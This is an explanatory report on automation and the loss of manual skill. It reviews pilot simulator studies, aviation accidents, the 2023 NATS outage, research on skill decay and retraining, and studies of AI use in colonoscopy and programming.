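The *flight management computer* holds the route as a series of points, with a height and speed for each. It tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to the next point when the aircraft reaches one. The *flight director* calculates how far to raise the nose or bank the wings to follow that route, and shows this as bars on the pilot's screen. The *autopilot* moves the controls, and the *autothrottle* adjusts engine power to hold the chosen speed.

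Hand-flying, like manual operation of a water works, can mean several things, depending on which of these devices the pilot leaves on. With the autopilot off and the flight director on, a pilot moves the controls but only has to follow the bars. To fly on *raw data*, the pilot turns both off and works out each correction from the basic instruments.

Officials at the FAA, the US aviation regulator, estimated that airline pilots use automation for 90% of flight time, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's audit of the agency, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). Nobody had checked this rough estimate across the industry, and only two of the nine airlines the auditors visited had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot.

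Long-haul pilots get the least practice at flying by hand because they rarely land. A pilot who hand-flies the last five minutes of each approach gets 80 minutes of practice a month from 16 landings, but only 10 to 15 minutes from two or three. Pilots get almost no practice at cruising height. Above 29,000 feet, aircraft are allowed to pass only 1,000 feet above or below each other, and airlines must use the autopilot to hold that separation.

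Some airlines' policies further reduce pilots' hand-flying practice. IATA, the airlines' trade association, surveyed 5,650 pilots for its *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* (2020). It found that some airlines require full automation except for take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it when conditions allow. At some airlines, pilots avoid hand-flying because managers deal strictly with any deviation from the planned path.

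### Three experiments

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from one airline. They flew a simulated approach in cloud with one engine shut down, a crosswind, and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. At the bottom of the approach they could not see the runway, so they had to climb away, which is hard with only one engine running because its thrust swings the nose to one side.

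An examiner judged that 78% of the pilots flew to the standard the airline wanted. The other 22% were tolerable but notably weaker, although every pilot had just passed a licence check. Total flying hours did not predict performance. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held their speed more steadily. The correlation was 0.44 after allowing for total hours, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the variation in speed control.

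The evidence has some weaknesses. The pilots were volunteers who reported their own practice, and those who enjoy hand-flying may have been better at it to begin with. Ebbatson also tested dozens of measures, so some would show a link by chance, but the link with speed was probably too strong to be due to chance.

In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann avoided relying on volunteers by having a European airline's roster department pick 126 pilots at random. Each pilot flew a ten-minute approach to Munich in gusty wind after the autopilot and flight director failed. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) gives the make-up of the four groups of pilots.

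| Group | Pilots | Average total flying hours | Average landings in past 30 days | Average years since flight school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 3,438 | 16.1 | 5.8 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 11,276 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 7,204 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 14,969 | 3.5 | 24.4 |

The short-haul pilots followed the approach path more accurately than the long-haul pilots. Whether a pilot flew short-haul or long-haul was a better predictor of accuracy than total flying hours or years since flight school. Long-haul first officers had twice as many flying hours as short-haul first officers but a seventh of the landings, and the extra hours had not made up for the missing landings.

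The long-haul pilots flew an Airbus A340 and the short-haul pilots an A320, a flaw in the comparison that random selection can't remove. Airbus designs the two to handle alike, but the A340 weighs more than four times as much. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues argue that the extra weight might even help in gusty wind, because a heavier aircraft is harder to push off its path.

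In their test of 57 pilots, seven of the 27 long-haul captains made errors large enough to break the limits for a pilot's licence, compared with two of the 30 short-haul first officers. If both groups had been equally likely to fail, the captains would have had at least seven of the nine failures about one time in 20. The groups' average errors differed much more clearly. However, the captains' latest simulator training had concentrated on decisions, while the first officers' had included hand-flying.

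In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) distinguished skill with the controls from the thinking that goes with it. They tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a NASA simulator. Only two of the pilots ever practised with all the automation switched off, but the group mostly kept to the assigned course, height and speed when flying by raw instrument readings.

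The 16 pilots did much worse when they had to navigate with radio beacons and a paper chart instead of the flight management computer, and only one made no mistakes. Fifteen still knew how to tune the beacon, but they lost their place in the procedure. Seven misjudged the point at which they should break off the approach, three descended below the minimum height, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards.

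The researchers also blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so every speed display in the cockpit was wrong. All 16 pilots noticed a problem, but 15 followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. A stall happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and pilots recover by lowering the nose and usually adding power. Fourteen pilots lowered the nose, but only five added power. Half of the group set off the warning between four and 13 times.

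During the flights, an experimenter asked every couple of minutes what the pilot was thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and took longer to sort out the false airspeed reading. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots could keep these thinking skills by actively following what the computer does. The correlation fits that idea but doesn't prove it, since pilots who struggle for some other reason may also let their minds wander more.

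### Where the studies conflict

Ebbatson and Haslbeck's group found that control skills fade without recent practice, while Casner and colleagues found them largely intact and saw no link with practice. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how they measured errors. Casner's group counted an approach as off course only when the needle reached the end of its scale, whereas Haslbeck's group used the stricter limit for pilot licensing. Casner's pilots also flew with all engines working, and there were only 16 of them, so a moderate effect of practice would be easy to miss.

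The results could all be explained if hand-flying gets rougher without practice but usually stays safe in easy conditions, with the safety margin disappearing when an engine fails or the wind is gusting. None of the studies tested the same pilots before and after years of using automation, so they show differences between pilots but don't measure a decline in any pilot's skills. They also didn't compare 747 pilots' navigation with that of pilots who flew before flight management computers, who may have made mistakes too.

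Pilots' own opinions are a poor guide to their manual skills. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments alone. On a five-point scale where 4 met the licence standard, their average scores ranged from 3.2 for take-offs down to 2.4 for holding patterns, according to the inspector general. Yet 80% said they usually hand-flew below 10,000 feet. Recent work adds few new measurements. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, still relies on experiments from the 1970s for how fast different skills fade, and adds that pilots who have done a lot of hand-flying in light aircraft often start out stronger in automated cockpits.

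### Air France 447

Investigations of the Air France flight 447 and Asiana flight 214 disasters only partly support the view of Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues that these disasters point to poor manual skill.

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when ice crystals blocked its speed sensors. The autopilot and autothrottle switched off. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

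The speed readings were wrong for only about a minute. If the pilots had kept the nose angle and engine power roughly unchanged, the aircraft would probably have kept flying until the readings came back, so manual handling was a direct cause of the accident. But France's accident investigators found that the two pilots at the controls had never been trained to hand-fly at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. In the thin air at that height, the same stick movement has a different effect than it does near the ground. The pilots could not have lost through disuse a skill they were never taught, so this part of the accident is an example of deskilling rather than skill decay.

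Confusing cockpit signals made things worse. When the speed readings failed, the flight control computers dropped the protection that normally stops an Airbus from stalling. The flight director's bars disappeared and came back several times, and at moments they indicated that the nose should go up. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the computers silenced it when the measured speed fell very low. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed reading rose and the warning started again.

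The crew never recognised that they were in a stall. Casner's pilots had the same trouble five years later in a simulator, where they knew researchers were testing them. Diagnosis seems to have mattered at least as much as handling, since even a pilot with excellent manual skills would have needed to know which way to push the controls.

### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Boeing 777 hit a sea wall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of the 307 people on board died. The weather was clear, but the radio beam that normally guides aircraft down the approach slope was out of service, so the pilots had to judge their descent by eye.

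The aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying chose an autopilot mode that made it start to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. He did not realise that this combination of settings stopped the 777's autothrottle from controlling speed. The speed fell to about 103 knots when it should have been 137. The crew were less than 100 feet up when they tried to climb away.

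According to a summary by the DOT Office of Inspector General, US investigators concluded that the crew did not properly understand the automation, failed to monitor their speed and broke off the approach too late. Their handling of the controls was not the main problem. For a while, none of the three pilots in the cockpit acted on a speed display that was working correctly.

Lack of practice still contributed. The pilot had only 43 hours on the 777 and found landing without the beam stressful. The airline encouraged pilots to use as much automation as possible. A pilot used to flying approaches by hand would probably have checked the speed every few seconds out of habit. Ebbatson found that recent hand-flying predicted how steadily pilots held their speed better than it predicted other aspects of their flying.

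Partial automation may also be harder to manage than none. When Casner's pilots climbed away from an approach by hand, they strayed from their assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases with the flight director and autothrottle on, but in only two of 32 on raw data. The researchers thought this busy phase had probably overwhelmed the pilots' scanning and control skills, but that does not explain why they did better on raw data. In the earlier descent, pilots also missed more assigned speeds with the autopilot off, though the difference could have been chance. The researchers suspected that the cause was the autothrottle, or the pilots' understanding of how it works when the autopilot is off. The Asiana crew were in a similar situation.

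### What regulators did

The FAA had warned airlines six months before the San Francisco crash. *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a safety alert from the regulator, reported an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low. Airlines did not have to follow this advice.

Three years later, the inspector general found that the FAA had not checked whether pilots were flying by hand more often. Two of the nine airlines the auditors visited discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, and its managers admitted that its pilots rarely if ever flew in them. Airlines did not record how much simulator time pilots spent flying by hand. A pilot who carried out checks on the FAA's behalf told the auditors that most candidates switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to reduce the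 risk of a mistake.

US rules became stricter, and by 2019 airlines had to train pilots in slow flight, stall recovery, loss of reliable airspeed, and hand-flown departures and arrivals. The airspeed and stall training covers what the Air France crew lacked. FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) went further and suggested that pilots sometimes fly the whole departure or arrival by hand, or even an entire flight where the rules allow.

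That alert also advised airlines against setting quotas, such as ten hours of hand-flying a month, without scientific evidence for them. The FAA had reason to be cautious, because the studies show that practice in the past month matters but not how many approaches are enough. Without a number, though, airlines and inspectors cannot easily tell when a pilot has practiced too little. The FAA also declined the inspector general's request to base training in monitoring on measurable standards.

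The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) combines guidance on manual flying, use of automation, monitoring, and control of the aircraft's speed and height. It is still only recommended practice. Werfelman (2022) reported in *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* that the FAA's draft suggested more opportunities for hand-flying.

In Europe, the debate has moved on to whether airliners always need two pilots at the controls. Under one proposal, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had planned to decide by 2027 but postponed the decision to 2030, according to Goytia's *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025). In June 2025, EASA published research it had commissioned and concluded that, with present cockpits, the arrangement could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as having two pilots.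 AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency wants further research and new technology before it goes ahead.

The Air France accident shows one of the risks. It began during cruise, shortly after the captain had left to rest, and two pilots working together could not make sense of the instruments. A pilot alone would have had to fly, diagnose the fault and call for help at the same time.

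### Air traffic control on 28 August 2023

Air traffic controllers still do much of their work by hand. They watch aircraft on radar and give pilots instructions by radio, while computers supply the details of each flight and warn of conflicts. If the radar fails, controllers can keep aircraft apart by time, using the positions that pilots report. On a busy route that might mean ten minutes between aircraft at the same height. At 480 knots, ten minutes is a gap of 80 nautical miles, while controllers using radar can normally allow a gap of five. The wider gaps reduce the number of aircraft a route can carry, as they do with trains on a railway without signals. No experiment like those on pilots seems to have measured how well controllers keep this skill.

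The failure of 28 August 2023 did not test it either. Britain's air traffic service, NATS, uses a computer system to receive airlines' flight plans and convert them for the controllers' screens. That morning the system received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly that it could not process, according to Aviation News' *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report*. The software confused two points on the route that had the same short name, one in North Dakota and one in northern France.

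The system stopped to avoid passing on data that might be wrong, and its backup took over. The backup had separate hardware and its own power supply but used the same logic, so it stopped at the same flight plan, as The Stack's *Legacy airlines exposing the tech meltdown behind bank holiday flight chaos* explains. A backup running the same program protects against hardware failure but not against a mistake in the program.

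Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand. They could enter about 60 an hour, compared with several hundred for the automatic system. At 60 an hour, the plans for 6,000 flights, roughly a busy summer day, would take 100 hours. NATS had about four hours of stored data and had to restrict traffic before it ran out. Controllers could still separate aircraft as well as ever, but they handled fewer because staff could not enter plans fast enough. Manual entry was also too slow for the food wholesalers who lost their ordering systems.

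Engineers got the system working again that afternoon, but by then aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. Airlines cancelled more than 1,500 flights, according to Airport Technology's *Report reveals cause of UK’s air traffic control outage*. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), Britain's regulator, estimated that the failure affected over 700,000 passengers. ITIJ's *New CAA interim report investigates air traffic control failure* reports that about 300,000 had their flights cancelled and 95,000 had delays of more than three hours. The head of IATA put the cost to airlines at close to £100 million, and airlines were in dispute with NATS over who should pay.

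The regulator appointed an independent panel, whose final report is the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure*. According to Computer Weekly's *Final report on Nats calls for improvements to contingency process*, the panel made 34 recommendations, including calling in suppliers much sooner and reviewing technical documentation. The fault had taken a long time to find. The engineer on call was at home, could not restart the system remotely and needed about an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS did not contact the manufacturer until more than four hours after the failure.

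## Does supervising automation erode skill, and how quickly?

The studies of pilots found that hand-flying gets rougher without recent practice, but they did not follow anyone through years of supervising a computer. Psychologists have directly measured how skills fade in other kinds of work, and a few have compared people who supervise a process with people who control it. Much of this research bears on an argument that Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made in 1983.

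### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, such as chemical works and power stations. Designers tend to see the operator as unreliable, so they automate every task they can. The operator is left with the tasks designers could not automate, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

Taking over requires skill with the controls, and that skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-judged adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots in both directions. Suppose a tank is 10 degrees too cool. A practised operator who over-corrects by 10% leaves it 1 degree too warm, then 0.1 degrees too cool. An operator who is out of practice and over-corrects by 80% leaves it 8 degrees too warm, then 6.4 too cool, and is still about 3 degrees out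 after five adjustments. If each adjustment takes ten minutes to show its effect, that is 50 minutes at the wrong temperature, during which the operator can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from the corrections.

Operators also need to understand the process well enough to work out what has failed. Bainbridge argued that people recall such knowledge easily only if they use it often, and that they acquire it only by acting and seeing the result. Operators need an up-to-date picture of the plant as well. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly from a computer starts without that picture.

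Watching the automation is no easier. Even motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens, so an alarm has to detect problems. Somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, as it did at Richmond's water plant. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

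Bainbridge added that if a computer makes better decisions than a person could, the person cannot check them as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. She was writing about computers that followed rules people had specified. The problem is worse with a learned system, because its operators may have no written rules to compare its decisions with.

Operators usually have to take over because something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual despite having had less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training. She also reported a concern that the operators of her day were relying on skills from their years of manual control, which later generations would not have.

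### What would count for or against it

Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies and her knowledge of industrial plants, and did not test it in an experiment. Her argument involves three kinds of loss. Experts may lose skills they no longer use, newcomers may never learn them, and supervisors may notice less even if they could still do the job. Any of these could happen without the others, so evidence for one doesn't establish the rest.

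If supervising automation erodes skill, people who supervise a process should handle its failures worse than equally trained people who control it themselves, and the gap should grow with time. The argument would be weaker if supervising were enough practice to maintain skill, or if professionals handled failures equally well however much of their work was automated. Even if skill does decline, automation may not make a plant more dangerous, because it may prevent more failures than out-of-practice operators mishandle.

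### How fast unused skills fade

In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled studies that tested people at the end of training and again after a period without practice. They expressed each loss as an *effect size*, the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores differ. At an effect size of −1, the average person performs about as well as someone who ranked 84th out of 100 at the end of training.

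Tatel (2023) reproduced their results in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, and repeated the analysis on studies from the same period, but only for skills that involve physical movement, such as typing or steering.

| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues, all skills | Comparisons | Tatel, accuracy of movement skills | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
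| Up to 7 days | −1.01 | 89 | −0.13 | 91 |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 | 13 | −0.75 | 9 |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 | 19 | −0.66 | 14 |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 | 33 | −0.71 | 67 |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 | 7 | −0.18 | 2 |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 | 11 | −1.12 | 6 |
| Over a year | −1.27 | 3 | −2.51 | 7 |

The first row of Arthur's figures leaves out three comparisons made within a day of training, which showed no loss. For intervals over a year, Tatel's text gives Arthur's result as −1.40 instead of the −1.27 in his table. The figures vary irregularly because each row covers different tasks and some rows contain very few studies. The large loss Arthur reports for the first week probably comes partly from tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables, which Tatel left out.

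Arthur's group found a larger loss for mental tasks (−1.15) than for physical ones (−0.75), and a much larger loss in accuracy (−1.02) than in speed (−0.33). If this applies to infrastructure, an operator who returns to manual work will probably remember how to turn a valve better than which valve to turn. Pilots in Casner's simulator study similarly had more trouble with navigation than with handling the aircraft.

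*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), an analysis of 457 reports, estimates that people who don't use a skill lose 0.08 standard deviations of accuracy a month. The loss is 0.06 for speed, and for tasks scored on speed and accuracy together. Half of the gain from training is lost after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for the combined measures. Tatel's dissertation, which analyses nearly the same studies, estimates that accuracy returns to its pre-training level after about 15 months.

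These rates are averages, and actual losses vary widely. The length of the gap explained only about 14% of the variation in accuracy losses between studies. People did better after the gap in 378 of Tatel's 1,352 comparisons, mostly when it lasted a week or less. Fewer than 3% of the gaps were longer than a year, so the estimates are weakest for the long gaps that matter most in infrastructure.

The average may overstate the loss for a trained operator, because skills from real work faded more slowly than skills from artificial laboratory tasks. But people often had several attempts when retested and improved as they went, which makes the loss look smaller than it was on the first attempt. Occasional use slowed the loss of accuracy. The American field crews who must train for a grid restart only once every two calendar years could go well past the 15-month mark between sessions. Many switch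 equipment in their ordinary work, though, which should preserve part of the skill.

### Does supervising count as practice?

Most people in these studies had stopped doing the task altogether. A control room operator still sees the process every day, which might preserve the skill.

Annette Kluge, a psychologist at Ruhr University Bochum, tested this with a simulated plant that separates waste water into clean water and gas. Starting it up means opening valves and switching on heaters in the right order and at the right times. Kluge (2016), in *Cognitive Readiness*, describes an experiment in which one group learned the start-up and then came back twice, a week apart, to run the plant normally for 20 minutes. A control group had no contact with the plant after training. Three weeks after training, both groups had to start the plant again.

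Kluge concluded that normal operation alone does not keep people ready for the unusual task. This supports Bainbridge, because the operators kept running the plant but never practised the task they would need. The experiment was short and the plant simple, and 40 minutes of normal running is very little compared with years in a control room. Those years may teach an operator a great deal about how a plant behaves, but they include a start-up only when the plant needs one.

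### When the automation fails

A person who still has the skill may be slow to notice that it's needed. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, pooled 18 experiments to see how this varies with the degree of automation. In a water works, less automated software might show the operator how cloudy the river is, more automated software would recommend a dose of coagulant, and software with still more automation would set the dose itself.

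With a higher degree of automation, people performed better and had less work while everything functioned, but they did worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that bigger trees fall harder. People were most likely to do worse after a failure if the automation had been choosing the action as well as analysing information. This fits Bainbridge's account, since operators who only watch the software don't have to think about the river as they would if they were choosing the dose themselves.

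Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, doubted that the degree-of-automation trade-off applied to real plants. They gave licensed nuclear operators realistic tasks in a full-scale control room simulator and did not find the trade-off.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the nuclear study could not settle the question ("DOA" stands for degree of automation). Under the lumberjack effect, more automation improves performance on ordinary days but worsens it when the automation fails. Their objection is reasonable, because if more automation made no difference to the operators at all, the experiment never produced the benefit that is supposed to come with the harm. Wickens and Onnasch were also defending their own analysis, and Jamieson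 and Skraaning their own experiment.

In a reply to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning raise a broader objection, that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can predict from simple experiments. On this view, 18 experiments could agree with each other and still be a poor guide to a nuclear plant.

There are several reasons why students in a laboratory and professionals in a plant might behave differently:

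- A student typically learns the task in an hour or two, so most of what they know about it may come from working with the automation. A licensed operator learned the plant over years.
- Nuclear operators work as a crew with written procedures and many independent displays, so one person's lapse is less likely to go unnoticed.
- Laboratory tasks often need a response within seconds, while many faults in a large plant develop over minutes.
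- Nuclear operators must practise failures regularly in simulators. A student may meet one for the first time in the experiment.

The last difference matters most for Bainbridge's argument. She held that people lose the ability to take over unless they practise it, and nuclear operators do practise it. Their result is therefore compatible with her argument, and may show that the training works. It is much less reassuring about a water works or a food warehouse, where nobody requires such practice. Full-scale simulator studies also tend to involve few crews, so they can miss a moderate effect.

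### AI in the colonoscopy clinic

The evidence so far concerns conventional automation or simple laboratory aids. The best-known field study of AI and skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyze the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI software in late 2021. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that all 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 procedures and that, once the software was introduced, they used it for randomly selected patients.

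Before the change, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, so the data are compatible with a loss anywhere from slight to severe. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

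Patients were randomly assigned to have AI or not, but the comparison between the earlier and later periods was not randomised. Part of the fall could have come from other changes over that time, such as in the mix of patients, the doctors' workload or how they approached examinations they knew to be unaided. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Each doctor did only about 40 unaided examinations in the earlier period and 34 in the later one. Detection fell at all four centres, which makes a local cause less likely, but The Hospitalist reports that the size of the fall varied greatly between them.

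The Hospitalist also gives figures that make the loss look less serious. Among patients in whom the doctors found any adenoma, the average number of advanced ones rose from 0.22 to 0.28. Multiplied by the detection rates, this comes to about 6 advanced adenomas per 100 examinations both before and after, so the doctors seem to have missed mainly the less advanced growths. The numbers are too small to be sure of this pattern, and some of the missed growths would have become dangerous later.

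It is also doubtful that the doctors had lost a skill through disuse. They kept doing colonoscopies throughout, many without the software, and a few months is a short time for someone who has done 2,000 procedures. They may have become used to waiting for the software to mark a spot, and so searched the screen less actively without it. Such a change in attention might reverse sooner than a loss of ability. Budzyń and colleagues described a negative effect on the doctors' *behaviour*.

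Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary in a medical journal on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's findings reassuring about doctors who use the same kind of software. Doctors might learn from software that marks what they have missed. Whether it improves or weakens their unaided skill probably depends on whether they look first and then check, or wait for the mark.

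### Skills that newcomers never learn

Doctors who train with the software from the start may never build the skill that a doctor with 2,000 colonoscopies could lose. This is harder to study than skill loss because the gap appears only when the new doctors have to work without the software.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic ran a randomised experiment with 52 programmers, mostly junior, who knew Python but not the code library that the task required. Half could use an AI assistant during the task. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without help.

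The programmers who had the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and the others averaged 67%. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes faster, a difference that could have been chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the programming task closest to taking over from a failed system. People who asked the assistant for explanations learned about as much as those who worked without it, while people who let it write the code learned least. The researchers did not assign these ways of working at random, so the better learners may have been more curious to begin with.

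Participants were randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant, so this study is stronger evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study. But it covered only one session, with a quiz immediately afterwards. It doesn't show whether people who work with AI for years catch up later, or whether plant operators would also learn less.

Of the three losses, the fading of unused skills has by far the best support. Hundreds of studies have found that skills fade without use, and they give a rough rate, although few of them lasted long or tested people in real control rooms. Laboratory studies clearly show poorer noticing, but researchers still dispute how much it affects trained professionals. There is least evidence on newcomers. Comparing people who learned a job before and after automation would take years, and the two groups would differ in other ways too. This may be the most serious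 research gap for infrastructure, because it concerns the people who will be on shift in twenty years.

### What retraining recovers

*Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018) compared ways of refreshing a skill on the simulated waste water plant. The study trained 240 engineering students for two hours, 80 in each of three experiments. In the first, the start-up always followed the same 13 steps. In the second, the last steps depended on a temperature. In the third, the students had to manage two sequences at once.

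A week after training, some groups had a refresher of about half an hour. One group practised the start-up four times with the manual. Another had a single attempt without it, after being told that a small town depended on them for its water. A third did exercises at a computer, such as putting the steps in order, without running the plant. A control group had no refresher. Two weeks after training, everyone started the plant without help. The table gives the average litres of gas produced at the end of training and on the first attempt two weeks later.

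| Refresher | Fixed steps | Steps depend on temperature | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 337, then 83 | 396, then 19 | 490, then 44 |
| Four practice runs | 329, then 207 | 378, then 106 | 435, then 294 |
| One test run | 363, then 135 | 407, then 160 | 481, then 159 |
| Exercises without the plant | unclear, then 113 | 351, then 1 | 469, then 157 |

One group's published starting figure is lower than the minimum output needed to stay in the experiment, so it is probably a misprint.

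Without a refresher, students' output fell by between three-quarters and 95% in two weeks, but this overstates how much they had forgotten. Frank and Kluge compared the best of four attempts at the end of training with the first attempt afterwards, and a single wrong step could leave the plant producing almost nothing. The share of possible mistakes that students made is a steadier measure. In the first experiment it rose from 11% to 53% without a refresher, and from 20% to 26% for students who had practised.

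Practice with the plant worked best overall. In the second experiment, the group that practised made far fewer mistakes than the group with one test run. It produced less gas, but that difference could have been chance. The practice group had four runs instead of one, so its advantage may come from repetition. The exercises failed completely in the second experiment, where students had to adapt their steps to the plant's condition.

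The same researchers had reached a similar result in 2014, in two experiments with about 22 people in each group. Practising or demonstrating the start-up after a week preserved the skill. Rehearsing it mentally or answering questions about it preserved the knowledge, but the skill faded somewhat. Utility staff whose refresher training is a written test may therefore remember a procedure but be unable to carry it out.

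*Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (2022), a review of 58 studies from Kluge's department, concludes that even minor refreshers slow the loss of complex mental skills. The gaps in practice average 17 weeks and run up to three years, much longer than in the two-week experiments, but most of the evidence still comes from periods much shorter than a career.

People also relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. Tatel describes Swift, a researcher who practised typing for 50 days in the early twentieth century, stopped for just over two years and then needed much less practice to recover. Hill, another early researcher, retested his own typing after 25 years and again after 50, when he was over 80. One explanation for faster relearning, from a theory Frank and Kluge draw on, is that the skill stays in memory and people lose only quick access to it.

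In an emergency, fast relearning helps only if there is time for it. A waterworks operator with a full water tower can make a poor first attempt and improve over the next hour. But a grid operator who connects too large a block of customers, or a signaller who clears the wrong train, may not get a second attempt. Staff in these jobs therefore need to practise before the skill fades, even if they could relearn it easily.

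Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that would be unrealistic. A very simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but practising fast reactions requires an accurate and expensive one. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of specific responses. She saw little sense in training operators to follow instructions and then relying on their intelligence.

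Refresher training can restore a manual skill that someone once had. It does much less for a person who has only ever supervised automation, who needs the full original training. A half-day session could restore a former manual operator's skills but only begin to train a colleague who has never run the system by hand, and attendance records would not show the difference.

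## How fast would a whole society lose the ability?

Nobody has measured how fast a country would lose the ability to run its infrastructure by hand. The people with the skill work for thousands of utilities, railways and wholesalers, and few of those organisations seem to count how many of their staff could work manually. A rough estimate is still possible, because researchers have studied several causes of the loss separately.

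Skilled people retire or change jobs, and their successors learn only the automated way. Skilled people who stay lose accuracy without practice. Engineers remove hand switches and handwheels when they refurbish a site. Drawings and manuals go missing, and manufacturers stop making spare parts. Argote (2013), in *Organizational Forgetting*, adds that social networks can decay, which at a utility might mean that nobody remembers whom to call at the neighboring company.

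### A simple model

Three of these causes fit into one formula:

usable capacity = skilled people × share of skill retained × share of sites workable by hand

The result is useful only when compared with the minimum crew, the number of fully practised people needed to keep the service going. Suppose a grid company needs 200 people at its substations to get through the first days without its control computers. It has 400 people who once learned the work and have kept 80% of their skill, and 95% of its substations still have working local controls. Its usable capacity is 400 × 0.8 × 0.95, or the equivalent of 304 fully practised people, about 1.5 times what it needs.

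If 5% of the skilled people leave each year and the company replaces none of them, half are gone in about 14 years. The company falls below its minimum after about eight years because it started with less than full skill. If everyone kept only 50% of their skill, capacity would be 190 on the first day, already below the minimum. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Capacity at the start | Years until capacity falls below 200 |
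|---|---|---|
| No change | 304 | 8 |
| 3% leave each year | 304 | 14 |
| 8% leave each year | 304 | 5 |
| The company fully trains replacements for half of the leavers | 304 | 17 |
| The company fully trains replacements for all leavers | 304 | Never, from departures alone |
| Only 300 skilled people at the start | 228 | 3 |
| 70% of sites workable by hand | 224 | 2 |
| 50% of skill retained | 190 | Already below |

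Over a generation, training replacements matters most, since nothing else in the table stops the decline. In any single year, retained skill matters more because it can drop quickly, but a refresher can restore it in people who once had it.

A company can also lose manual capacity while every post is filled, so its staffing figures would not show the loss. Suppose it replaces everyone who leaves with people who only ever supervise the automation, and each of them is worth a quarter of a practised person when working by hand. Even if the older staff kept all their skill and every site kept its switches, the company's 400 employees would be worth fewer than 200 practised people after about 21 years.

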